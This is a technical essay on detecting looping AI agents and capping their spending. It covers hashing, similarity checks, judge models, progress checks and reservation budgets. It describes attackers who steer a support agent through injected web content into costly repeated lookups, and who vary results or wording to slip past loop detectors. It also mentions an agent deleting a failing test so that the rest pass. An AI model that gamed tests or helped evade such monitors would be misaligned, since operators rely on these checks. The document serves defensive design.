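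When the count restarts also matters. OpenHands examines only the history since the last user message, and Gemini CLI resets its detector with each new prompt. These resets suit a coding agent, whose user normally wants the loop to stop, but a malicious customer of the shop could keep resetting the count by writing "please continue". OpenRouter keeps its counts across new messages and when a program saves and resumes the conversation, which is better for an agent that serves the public.

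When Gemini CLI first detects a loop, it interrupts the reply, tells the model what it detected and lets it try again. The code change *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by aishaneeshah, ends the turn at the second detection, even if that loop is of a different kind. The retry uses one of the agent's remaining turns, so it cannot extend a run beyond its step cap.

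Users have also reported false alarms. LyalinDotCom's *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* describes a Gemini CLI warning set off by one slow search through a large folder, although no call was repeated. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains that its loop detection interrupted an agent that was sensibly trying other ways to click a button beyond the edge of the page.

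Gemini CLI has a second check, in which a language model reads the recent turns and judges whether the agent is stuck. This check misclassified batch work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop. SandyTao520 (2026) reports in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that the model had not received the user's original request or any instruction to compare the arguments of the calls. The developers corrected both faults and delayed the check's first run from turn 30 to turn 40. An automated code review pointed out that the request, now passed to the model, may contain text meant to manipulate it.

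### Removing differences that do not matter

Normalised comparison rewrites each call in a standard form before hashing it. The host can do this in four steps, using rules for each tool.

Normalisation begins with field order and spacing. A model may write the recipient before the message in one call and after it in the next, which changes the string but not the effect. The host reads the arguments into a data structure and writes them out again in a fixed order. *Doom-loop detection for repeated tool call patterns*, from the code of another agent, does this before computing the hash.

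Next, the host fills in default values. If `search_orders` returns page 1 when the model gives no page number, a call without a page number and a call for page 1 are the same. The host must do this before the next step, because a default may itself be a name that it needs to look up.

The host then resolves names to identifiers. A customer's name, account number and phone number may all refer to the same record in the shop's database. The host should look up that record itself instead of asking the model whether two names refer to the same person, since an attacker may have influenced the model. It should also pass the resolved value to the tool. Otherwise, the tool might interpret the original argument differently and text a different phone from the one the host counted.

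Finally, the host drops fields that do not affect the result, such as a request number or the model's stated reason for the call. It is safer to list the fields that matter than the fields to ignore, because an ignore list misses any new or invented field, which then makes every call look different. OpenRouter gives the example of a model that adds a fresh timestamp to each call and so never triggers the standard check.

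The normalisation rules have to differ between tools. A page number affects the result of a search, so dropping it would make requests for ten pages of an order history look like one call repeated ten times.

### Counting by target

Suppose the support agent makes five calls to `send_sms`. If the model gives no recipient, the tool texts the customer in the current chat, whose account number is 4471.

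| Call | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 212-555-0142 | Your parcel will arrive on Friday. |
| 2 | (212) 555-0142 | Your parcel will arrive on Friday. |
| 3 | 2125550142 | Your parcel arrives Friday. |
| 4 | account 4471 | New delivery date: Friday. |
| 5 | none given | We expect to deliver on Friday. |

The exact-match check records five different calls. Putting the fields in a fixed order changes nothing here, and applying the default gives call 5 the same recipient as call 4. After the host resolves the account number and writes every phone number in international format, all five calls have the recipient +12125550142. Calls 1 and 2 are now identical, which leaves four different calls. The host can't ignore the message when comparing calls, because the customer receives it.

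To catch more repeats, the host has to count something other than identical calls. It can count calls by target, here the phone number, and ignore the other arguments. The five calls then count as five texts to one phone. With a limit of two texts per phone, the host would refuse the third call however the model worded the message.

The right target depends on the harm. For refunds it could be the order or the account that receives the money, and for `web_lookup` it could be the page's address. If the shop counts refunds only by order, a customer with six orders could receive six refunds, so the shop may also need to count by customer.

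OpenRouter's kit supports this kind of count through a setting called `loopKey`, which lets a developer specify the fields that make two calls the same. If a custom rule fails, the kit logs a warning and goes back to comparing all the inputs, which is the weaker check. The kit compares the arguments as the model wrote them, before any other code changes them, so the rule itself has to do the normalising. A call with changed inputs also resets the tool's count. If the key is the phone number, an agent that alternates between two phones would never build up a count for either. For actions with side effects, the host should keep a running total for each target instead.

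### Comparing results as well as calls

An agent may have a good reason to make the same call twice. After changing an order, it may search for the order again to confirm the change. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, therefore count a repeat only if the call and its result both recur. If aₜ is the tool call at step t, κ(aₜ) is the same call with spacing and argument order normalised, and oₜ is the result, the signature of the step is

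xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Step t is a repeat if xₜ equals the signature of any earlier step, which requires the results to match byte for byte. An agent that repeatedly checks whether a job has finished is not looping by this definition, as long as each answer contains something new.

*DeLoop* reports the loop rate, the share of runs with at least one repeat, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that agents solve through tool calls. It also reports the rate when the host replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The paper's training method, also called DeLoop, pairs each repeated action with the first later action that broke the loop and trains the model to prefer the later one.

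| Model | Full history | Shortened history | Shortened history, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | not trained |

These figures include every run with at least one repeat, so a detector with a threshold of five would stop fewer runs. The history limits were also very tight, at 4,096 tokens for the open models and 1,400 for Gemini. Still, accidental loops are common, and in every model except Llama they became more common when the history was shorter.

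A further experiment explains the increase. Qwen3-8B repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when it could see the record of that call, and in 48.8% when the researchers deleted the record. The host should therefore keep its own list of past calls when it shortens the conversation. OpenClaw has a separate check for this situation, which is on by default. It ends the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times after the host has condensed an overlong conversation.

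Comparing results as well as calls prevents many false alarms. In the runs with a shortened history, 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps repeated both a call and its result, and another 10.6% repeated a call but returned something new. A check that ignored results would have flagged both groups, and about three in ten of the flagged calls would have returned new information. However, new information does not always mean progress. With the full history, runs with such calls had twice the odds of failure of runs without them, perhaps because harder tasks require more checking.

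Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that responds to a repeated call by returning the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. It prevented nearly all the repeated executions, but the model still issued a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task. A blocker can therefore stop a text message from being sent twice, but the host needs a separate limit on model calls. Training the model reduced token use to 12,700 per task with about the same success rate, but only operators who can train their own model can use this approach, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker.

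### When the attacker writes the results

A rule that requires identical results lets whoever writes the results control the check. The service behind `web_lookup` could add a new reference number or a different sentence to every page it returns. The agent could then request the same page forty times without any two steps having the same signature. The polymorphic attack of Zhang and colleagues already varies the format and length of its results. According to OpenClaw, the check it runs after condensing a conversation never ends a run while results are changing, so an attacker could keep the run going by changing the results.

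Normalising the results helps if the differences are predictable. OpenClaw ignores the duration and process number of a shell command, and removes message numbers and timestamps from the confirmations of sent messages. The OpenHands developers agreed in *Fix/update controller is_stuck()* to compare the content of a command's output without its identification number. These rules work on a trusted tool with a known format, but not on a page of ordinary prose, because the attacker can change any word in it.

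The host should therefore decide for each tool whether to ignore a repeated call when it returns a new result. For `search_orders` it usually can, although an order may contain text that a customer typed. For `web_lookup`, the host should count identical requests regardless of the result. The result is also irrelevant for `send_sms` and `issue_refund`, because a second text reaches the customer even if its confirmation number is new.

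### Polling, paging and batch work

Some legitimate work looks like a loop under any of these rules. An agent polling a slow job, for example, may make the same call and get "still running" ten times in a row. Raising the threshold would let the agent wait, but each check would require another model call. The host can reduce these calls by doing the waiting itself. The agent makes one call, and the host returns the result when the job finishes or a maximum waiting time has passed. The host must also limit how often the agent can start a new wait. Otherwise, the customer in the *OverServe* experiment, whose job never finished, could still keep the agent busy, though at a slower pace.

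Paging causes the opposite problem, because the page number makes every call different. The host can count calls per query, ignoring the page number, and base the limit on how many pages legitimate runs read. If order histories rarely exceed six pages, for example, a limit of eight pages per query leaves some room. The host should not rely on an outside service for the page count, since an attacker could report a thousand pages.

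In batch work, the agent performs one action on many targets. Counting calls by target handles this well, because each file or customer appears once or twice. A check that counts calls by tool name alone would raise the same false alarm as Gemini CLI's judging model.

### What normalising cannot fix

Normalising spacing, defaults and identifiers cannot match a reworded search to the original, because free text has no standard form. The host could count every `web_lookup` call to the search service as a repeat, but that would be an ordinary quota on lookups. Shell commands are just as difficult because many different commands can have the same effect. Comparing what the calls mean, or checking whether they advance the task, can catch some of these cases.

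Broader definitions of repetition also catch more useful work. Chen, Singh and colleagues looked for near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with different arguments that return the same result or differ only by a small edit. With the full history, near-duplicates occurred in 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's runs, and more often in runs that solved the task than in runs that failed. A host that stopped every run with a near-duplicate would therefore interrupt most of the successful runs.

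Normalising also fails when the targets really are different. If an attacker steers the support agent into texting forty customers once each, the count for each phone number is one. An attacker who runs a website can supply a new page address for every lookup. Counting by domain would group those pages, but the attacker can register more domains. In both cases the harm comes from the total number of texts or lookups, and only a quota on that total limits it.

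## Detecting repetition by similarity of meaning and by lack of progress

The shop's support agent can search for "parcel strike dates" and then for "when are the couriers walking out". Normalised comparison treats these as different calls, although the second search adds little. The host can detect the repetition by comparing what the calls mean or by checking whether they affect the task.

### Comparing calls by meaning

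An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, usually several hundred or more. Training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each number in a and the matching number in b. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

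A similarity check applies this measure to tool calls. The host writes the tool name and arguments as text, embeds the text, and compares the vector with those of recent calls, such as the last ten. If any score exceeds a threshold, the host flags the new call. Embedding a short text takes far less compute than calling the agent's main model, so the host can check every call.

Counting shared words takes even less computation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent's reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "Parcel strike dates" and "dates of parcel strike" score exactly 75%, just too low to be flagged. The search about couriers walking out shares no words with either, so it scores zero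 against both.

The same evaluation also found that one model made an identical call on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% of its samples, although it did not tend to get stuck in its reasoning. Another model kept returning to a plan that had already failed. A check on either the reasoning text or the calls can therefore miss loops that a check on the other would catch.

### The suggested threshold of 0.95

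*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests that an agent is probably stuck if the cosine similarity between consecutive actions exceeds 0.95. This threshold appears in the answer to a quiz question, with no test or citation to support it. The answer ends by recommending a cap on iterations, hash-based detection and escalation to the user, but not the similarity check.

A similarity threshold of 0.95 may be strict for one embedding model and loose for another, because some models give high scores even to unrelated texts. Embedding the whole call also raises all the scores, because the tool name and field names are the same every time.

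A short literature search in December 2026 found no published test of an embedding check on tool calls, with or without an attacker who adapts to it. An operator using one has to set the threshold from the agent's own logs, by labeling pairs of past calls as repeats or distinct and comparing the two groups' similarity scores for each tool.

### Evidence from semantic caches

The closest measured evidence concerns semantic caches, which save money by reusing a model's answers. The cache stores each answer with the embedding of its question. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer without calling the model. Like a loop detector, it has to decide from embeddings whether two texts amount to the same request.

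Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, explain why no threshold is reliable for this decision. Adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer but barely change the question's embedding. Two questions that need different answers can therefore have a higher similarity score than two that need the same answer, so any threshold that accepts the second pair also accepts the first. Earlier studies they cite found such overlapping scores in ordinary traffic.

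A better formula for comparing vectors would not solve this. Let Y be whether the stored answer is valid for the new question, X the full text of both questions and the answer, and Z the two question embeddings. In information theory, I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y, and

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information about Y that the text contains and the embeddings lack. If the term is above zero, no calculation on the embeddings alone can recover that information. In a tool call, the missing information may be one digit of an order number.

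Attackers can exploit the threshold without knowing its value. The attacker in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) has no access to the cache's embedding model, vectors or threshold. The attacker tunes a text against a public embedding model and infers from the service's behaviour whether the cache returned a stored answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that texts tuned this way can also work against other embedding models.

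Cache attackers make different questions look alike so that a victim receives a planted answer. An attacker who wants to keep an agent running must instead make useless calls look different from one another. This is probably easier. A cache attacker's text must both match the victim's question and produce the malicious answer, and when Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to their defence, the texts that evaded it rarely still produced that answer. A web lookup costs the shop one cent however the agent words it, so rewording it doesn't weaken the attack. But the attacker has less direct control over the wording, because the model writes the calls and the attacker can influence them only through the text the model reads.

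A proper test of a loop detector would measure both missed repeats and false alarms. *LaCache* (2026), which tests another defence for semantic caches, reports hit rates for both harmless paraphrases and attack pairs. For tool calls, the matching figures would be the share of useless repeats the detector catches when an attacker varies them, and the share of useful calls it wrongly flags.

### Repeats that look different and calls that look alike

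The table gives four pairs of calls from the support agent. The scores are estimates for a typical embedding model, not measurements.

| First call | Second call | Same act? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund $20 on order 10482 | refund $20 on order 10428 | no | very high |
| page 3 of the order history | page 4 of the order history | no | very high |
| text: "Your parcel arrives Friday." | text: "We expect to deliver on Friday." | yes | fairly high |
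| search: "parcel strike dates" | search: "when are the couriers walking out" | yes | lower |

A similarity threshold low enough to catch the two real repeats would also flag the refunds on different orders and the pages of the history. The coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* uses an exact-match check instead, which reminds the model that it is repeating itself after five identical calls in a row. This check doesn't mistake paging for repetition, but it misses every reworded search.

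The host can reduce both errors by comparing order numbers, page numbers and recipients exactly, and embedding only free text such as a search query or a message. Two refunds on different orders then never match. This works less well for `web_lookup`, where nearly all the information is in the free text.

### How small error rates add up over a run

A detector that checks every call has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a share p of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a run of n calls is

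1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags each legitimate call with probability p = 0.5%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a legitimate run of n = 40 calls is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

| Wrong flags per call | 3 calls | 10 calls | 40 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.3% |
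| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 87.1% | over 99.9% |

To interrupt fewer than 1% of 40-call runs, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one call in 4,000. The bottom row of the table suggests that detectors may be far from that rate. Zhang, Yao and colleagues improved on plain similarity by also testing whether deleting part of the stored question raises its score. Their defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries but wrongly rejected 5% of valid matches. That error rate is tolerable for a cache, where a wrong rejection only means calling the model once more, but too high for an agent that stops at every wrong flag.

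Attacks are also rare, so most flags would be false. Suppose that one of 1,000 runs, each with forty calls, is under attack, and that the detector always catches attacks. The detector would also flag about 182 legitimate runs, so a reviewer would find one attack among about 183 flagged runs.

In practice, wrong flags cluster in tasks such as paging and batch work, where many legitimate calls look alike, so they are not independent. At a rate of 0.5% per call, a 40-call run has 0.2 wrong flags on average. If the affected runs had ten wrong flags each, only 2% of runs would be affected. But these would tend to be the same kinds of run, such as those for customers with many orders, and those customers would rarely get an answer.

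Requiring several flags before acting lowers the rate, but by less than the formula predicts when errors cluster. It also makes detection easier to evade, because an attacker can keep the count low by mixing a few unrelated calls in with the useless ones.

### A model as judge

The host can use a language model, instead of comparing vectors, to judge whether the agent is stuck. The model can consider the task, and may correctly classify forty refunds on forty orders as a legitimate batch.

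*The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested such a judge on a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B. After every second step, the same model read the three most recent steps and classified the run as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it found a problem, it wrote brief advice for the agent. The checks increased computation by about 11% and reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops. On more structured tasks, such as decisions about databases, the effect was neutral or negative.

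Khan and Khan call this a feasibility study. The main experiment used six tasks, with six reasoning steps per run and three runs per condition. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the judge was a copy of the model it judged. They also tried a detector that reads the model's internal activations during its normal work, which added no measurable overhead. The detector ranked a degraded step above a normal one 84% of the time, but it was trained on only 35 examples with approximate labels. It also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers do not normally give.

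The 11% may not apply to an agent with a long conversation. Over forty calls, the support agent reads 860,000 input tokens. A judge that reread the whole conversation after every second call would add 440,000, or 51%. If it read only the last three tool results and a 500-token instruction, it would add at most 70,000, or 8%, but it could miss a cycle longer than three steps. The judge has to read text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can also make the judge expensive to run. The host should therefore limit the input to each check as well as count its tokens.

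The host can save money by calling the judge model only when a simple rule flags suspicious behavior. *CANDID* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Its rule treats clicks at nearby positions as the same action, so it catches an agent that alternates between two almost identical clicks. The judge then assesses whether the agent needs a new approach. But an attacker who avoids triggering the rule also avoids the judge. *CANDID* also does not let the agent end the task while it is recovering from a loop, which helps an agent that gives up too early but would prolong a run that an attacker wants to keep going.

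A judge needs a definition of being stuck, and the available definitions leave much to its discretion. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares k steps with the k steps before them and reports a loop if the later steps repeat the earlier ones without observable progress. When a language model makes the comparison, it answers yes or no instead of applying a similarity threshold, so the operator has no number to adjust. The check also needs 2k steps before it can report anything. The instructions in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) include failing "to make meaningful progress for several steps" among the signs of being stuck, without saying what progress is or how many steps count. They also tell the judge to report that the agent completed its task whenever it was not stuck, although an agent can work steadily and still fail.

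### Checking progress against the host's records

A progress check tests whether calls change the state of the task, regardless of how they are worded. After each call, the host reads that state from its own records, and it stops the run if a set number of consecutive calls leave it unchanged. The host ignores claims of progress from the model or a tool, since an attacker may have influenced either.

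Chen and colleagues build their host around this principle. Before a run starts, the host divides the task into subtasks and gives each one a completion test that the agent cannot see. The test checks the business's own data, such as an order record or the status of a payment, and does not accept the word "completed" in a tool result as proof. The host can also withhold the budget for the next subtask until the previous one passes. Within a subtask, it uses fixed rules, not a model, to look for runs of calls that produce no verified change.

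For a refund request, the shop's host could use three milestones: the order database confirms that the order belongs to the customer, the payment records show the refund, and the message log shows a confirmation text. Legitimate chats rarely need more than 14 paid lookups, so the host might stop the run after 15 calls without a new milestone. The agent could then make up to 14 fruitless calls before the call that reaches each milestone, and 15 more after the last milestone, for a maximum of 3 × 15 + 15 = 60 calls.

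This limit is firm only because the list of milestones is finite and each counts once. If every change to a record counted as progress, a steered agent could keep restarting the count by adding and deleting the same note on a ticket. In the *OverServe* attack, a host that counted changes to the staff directory as progress would have let the agent continue, but one that tested only whether the job was complete would have stopped it. The shop still needs its quota of 20 paid lookups, because sixty calls is far more than that.

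Chen and colleagues tested their framework on simulated customer-service tasks in which tools returned false timeout errors. With four false timeouts per task, the framework reduced the token use of an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash by only 5.1%, from 218,300 to 207,200, and raised its task completion rate from 43% to 48%. Four errors are too few to create a long loop, so the experiment hardly tests the progress check where it should help most. It also does not separate the effect of the progress check from the effects of the framework's budgets and recovery rules.

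### When the progress signal is wrong

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software, and describes both the need for progress checks and the damage a bad one can do. One agent made the same call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so no error count stopped the loop. The platform now stops an agent after four identical calls, or after four turns that neither change anything nor obtain new information. Reading a file again counts as new information only if its contents have changed.

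The platform's first progress check stopped some agents that were making progress. After each repair attempt, it recorded the identifiers of the remaining failures. For one class of failure, the identifier was the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The progress check therefore stopped every such repair on the third round. In one run, the number of completed components fell from all six to three. One of the stopped agents had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and a single missing dictionary key caused both remaining failures.

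Before relying on a progress signal, an operator can test it by replaying one run that was improving and one that was stuck. The signal should change during the first run and stay constant during the second. Shaikh and colleagues used such replays to confirm their fix.

The records must also belong to the current run. On the same platform, a test expected one event in a log but found three, because events from earlier attempts were still there, so the agent could not pass however good its code was. In twelve incidents, the platform's own controls rejected correct work. In the most expensive of these, an agent ran for 107 turns without one accepted change because it had no permission to read the file that contained the fault. Stopping such a run saves money, but the next run will fail in the same way unless the operator repairs the control.

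These cases come from a single system, and the team that built it diagnosed the faults. They show how progress checks can fail, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Tasks with and without a record of progress

Progress checks suit tasks whose result appears in a record that the host controls, such as the status of an order, support ticket or payment. Software tests also work if the agent cannot change them. Roitman warns of an agent that deletes a failing test to make the rest pass, so the host should run its own copy of the tests.

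Even in these tasks, useful work may leave the record unchanged for a while. An agent looking for a software fault may read twenty files before it edits one, and the number of failing tests stays the same until then. The limit on calls without progress has to allow for this, so an attacker also gets that many calls.

For code, Roitman suggests watching for a repeated error message, a score that has stopped improving, or edits that keep getting smaller. Shrinking edits are a risky signal because the last correction is often small. The agent that needed to change only one dictionary key to succeed would have looked stalled by this measure.

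Open-ended research has no comparable record of progress. An agent that searches for evidence of a side effect and finds none after thirty queries may have done its job well. The host could count new documents or new web addresses, but a malicious site can supply as many as the agent will read. The host could also require a saved draft after every ten searches, but the agent can fill a draft with worthless text. Deciding whether a new document helps answer the question takes judgement, and only another model is available to make that decision during the run.

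### Using similarity to warn and counts to stop

A similarity check cannot guarantee a maximum cost, because an agent can make any number of calls that score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the check does not flag two calls as similar if their embeddings are more than about 18 degrees apart. In two dimensions, at most 19 directions can all be that far apart, but an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for far more distinct calls than any run will need. A check that compares each call with only the last ten is weaker still, because the agent can repeat an old search after ten other calls.

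The check can still save money when it works. Suppose the support agent keeps rewording one search and the host pauses the run after the fifth lookup. By then the shop has spent about $0.13 on search fees and uncached input tokens. If the agent had continued until it reached its quota of 20 lookups, the shop would have spent $1.12.

A false alarm should therefore do little harm. When a similarity check or a judge flags a possible loop, the host can delay the next call or ask a person to look at the run. Refunds and messages can wait for approval while order searches continue. An immediate stop would have been a mistake in one of the platform's runs. According to Shaikh and colleagues, the progress detector reported a stall 23 times without ending a component that was still improving, and the run eventually passed all 21 required checks.

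Quotas, step caps and budgets should provide the final stop, because they apply however the agent words its calls. A progress check can also end a run if its milestones come from the host's records and each counts only once. A warning must never reset those counts or add to the budget, or an attacker could trigger warnings to keep the agent running.

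## Spending budgets within one run

A cap on calls limits spending only if each call has a known maximum price, and the price of a model call rises during a run. The support agent's first model call costs $0.008 in input tokens without caching, and its fortieth costs $0.16. A spending budget limits the total directly. The host keeps a running total of what the calls cost and refuses further calls once the run has spent its budget. The main design choice is whether to check the total before or after each call.

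### Checking after the call

The simplest budget uses the token counts that the provider reports after each call. The host converts the tokens to dollars, adds the amount to a running total, and refuses the next call if the total has reached the limit. By then the agent has already made the call that crossed the limit.

When calls run one at a time, a run exceeds its budget by less than the cost of one call, which is often tolerable. Zhang and colleagues built an attack sequence that made the model write long replies, and their $0.10 limit stopped it at $0.105. The overshoot matters more when one call can be expensive. At the shop's prices, a call with a 500,000-token prompt costs $2 before the model writes anything.

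Khan tested five common ways to keep an agent within a $0.02 budget when it kept retrying after an error. Three limited only steps or turns, using settings in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two tracked cost but checked it after each call. All five exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which checks before each call, never did.

The comparison puts the step limits at a disadvantage because nobody designed them to measure dollars, but operators do use them for that purpose. The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because Khan had switched off the model's random variation, which made the runs nearly identical. In another 160 runs on two models, with varying randomness, the library never exceeded the budget or refused a call that would have fit within it.

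### Reserving before the call

To prevent the overshoot, the host sets aside the highest possible cost of a call before making it:

1. Compute the most the call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply.
2. In one indivisible step, compare this amount with the free part of the budget and reserve it if it fits. If it does not fit, refuse the call.
3. Make the call, sending the provider the same maximum reply length.
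4. Read the actual usage and record its cost as spent. This is settlement.
5. Return the rest of the reservation to the free part of the budget.

Suppose the support agent is about to make its tenth model call, with a prompt of 11,000 tokens. The provider charges $5 per million tokens for writing input to the cache, which is more than the ordinary price of $4, so the host has to assume the cache price for the whole prompt, or $0.055. If output costs $20 per million tokens and the host allows replies of up to 1,000 tokens, the reply can add $0.02, so the host reserves $0.075 for the call.

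The call costs much less. The provider finds 10,000 of the input tokens in its cache and charges $0.002 for them. The other 1,000 cost $0.005, and a 200-token reply costs $0.004. The host records $0.011 as spent and returns $0.064 to the budget.

Let S be the money spent, R the money reserved for calls in progress and F the free money. At every moment

S + R + F = B

where B is the budget. A reservation moves money from F to R, and the host refuses any reservation that would make F negative. Settlement moves the actual cost from R to S and the remainder back to F. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S can never exceed B.

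A host can also limit the length of a reply so that the call fits within the remaining budget. The agent library described in *Concordat* (2026) lowers the maximum length of the next reply to the number of tokens left in the budget. This uses more of the budget, but the reply may be cut off in the middle of a tool call or a sentence. Chen and colleagues forbid shortening replies this way, and their host refuses the call instead. A host that does shorten replies must first subtract the cost of the prompt from the budget, because the provider charges for the prompt too.

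### Calls that run in parallel

Suppose a run has spent $0.95 of a $1.00 budget and starts ten sub-agents. All ten check the total before any of them has finished a call. Each finds that the total is below $1.00 and makes a call that costs $0.10, which brings the total to $1.95.

Estimating the cost first does not solve this. If the run had already spent $0.90, each of the ten sub-agents would correctly find that a $0.10 call fits the budget, and the total would reach $1.90. The host also has to reserve the money for each call before it runs. The first sub-agent to ask would then get the last $0.10, and the host would refuse the other nine. If the run had already spent $0.95, the host would refuse all ten.

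This fault had caused several of the overruns in the catalogue. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents making real model calls. The table gives amounts in units of a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, except in the last row, where a shorter prompt cost 1 unit. The host's estimate was 31 units throughout.

| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
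| shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| shared total with lock and reservation, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| separate share for each sub-agent, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| the same, with a larger budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| shared total with lock and reservation, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The careless version exceeded the budget in every run, and the four disciplined versions never did. However, the locked Python version ran only one call on a budget of 60, which could have covered two at their actual cost of 23 each, because it reserved 31 per call and two reservations did not fit. The refused sub-agents could have waited, since settling the first call left 37 units free, enough to reserve a second. A host should therefore queue a call that fails only because other reservations are outstanding, and refuse a call outright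 only when settling those reservations could not free enough money.

The fault is easy to miss in testing. When Khan varied the budget, the careless version overspent only if the three calls together cost more than the budget. Tests with a generous budget will pass, so at least one test should use a budget too small to cover all the parallel calls.

A single agent that makes one call at a time needs none of this machinery. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimate also stayed within the budget in all 30 of its runs. Khan's library adds protection against developer mistakes. In Python, the developer has to remember the lock, whereas the library represents the budget as a value that the Rust compiler does not let a program copy. The compiler rejected all three attempts to write the careless version.

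A lock in one program does not protect the budget if the run spans several programs. Microsoft found this while testing its own budget system, TokenOps. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate processes, each with its own counter, so a $2 budget for the run let each agent spend $2, yet the system passed every test. The developers fixed this by moving the count to one shared ledger.

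By default, however, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after each call, to save a network trip. Two processes can then act on an outdated total, as the ten sub-agents did. An operator who needs a firm limit must choose the strict setting, which reads the shared ledger before every call. The read and the reservation must also be one operation, since two strict reads can still return the same total.

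### How much to set aside

A reservation protects the budget only if it is at least as large as the bill. The host doesn't know the exact number of tokens in advance unless it uses the provider's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so it has to estimate high. Khan's simplest estimator works from the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved about four to six times the actual cost on average, but a minority of large overestimates raised that average, and the median was 2.51 times. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.11 times. Counting with the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation down to 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

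When calls run one at a time, each settlement returns the excess reservation before the next call, so over-reserving doesn't increase spending and only leaves some money unused at the end. In one test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The host served 22 tasks and refused 18, spending $0.0404. The average reservation was about one cent, or 5.64 times the actual cost, and about one cent was left over. With ten calls in progress at once, ten such reservations would be outstanding, and the host might refuse or delay many calls that it could afford.

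The maximum reply length is often the easiest part of the reservation to reduce. At $20 per million tokens, a limit of 32,000 tokens adds $0.64 to every reservation, even if typical replies cost less than a cent. The support agent rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens, so a limit of 1,000 would rarely cut off a reply.

Underestimating is the more serious error. In Khan's tests, complicated tool definitions produced up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the byte count suggested, nearly exhausting the twofold margin used for Anthropic's models. An attacker could fill a tool result with text that splits into unusually many tokens, and Khan warns that a margin measured on ordinary prompts may not cover such text. Exact counting is worth the delay for agents that read untrusted pages. As a second safeguard, Chen and colleagues' host freezes the account and ends the run if a bill exceeds its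 reservation, so the error cannot repeat.

#### Hidden reasoning

Many models produce hidden reasoning that the provider charges for as output. According to Khan, these hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply, and the maximum reply length does not limit them, so the actual cost can exceed the reservation. Khan recommends setting the provider's own limit on reasoning and adding that amount to each reservation, with the host's budget as a backup. On models with extended reasoning, reservations were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

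Providers differ on whether reasoning counts towards the reply limit, and their rules change, so an operator should test the model in use. The operator can send a hard problem with a low reply limit and compare the billed output with the limit. If reasoning counts towards the limit, the ordinary reservation is safe.

#### Wrong or missing usage reports

Settlement relies on the provider's report of what it charged. Khan cites four bug reports for the Pydantic AI framework in which usage figures were missing or wrong, and simulates the consequences. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget, by 13.9% on average. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded it, by 137.9% on average. Comparing the account with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average overrun to 22.9%.

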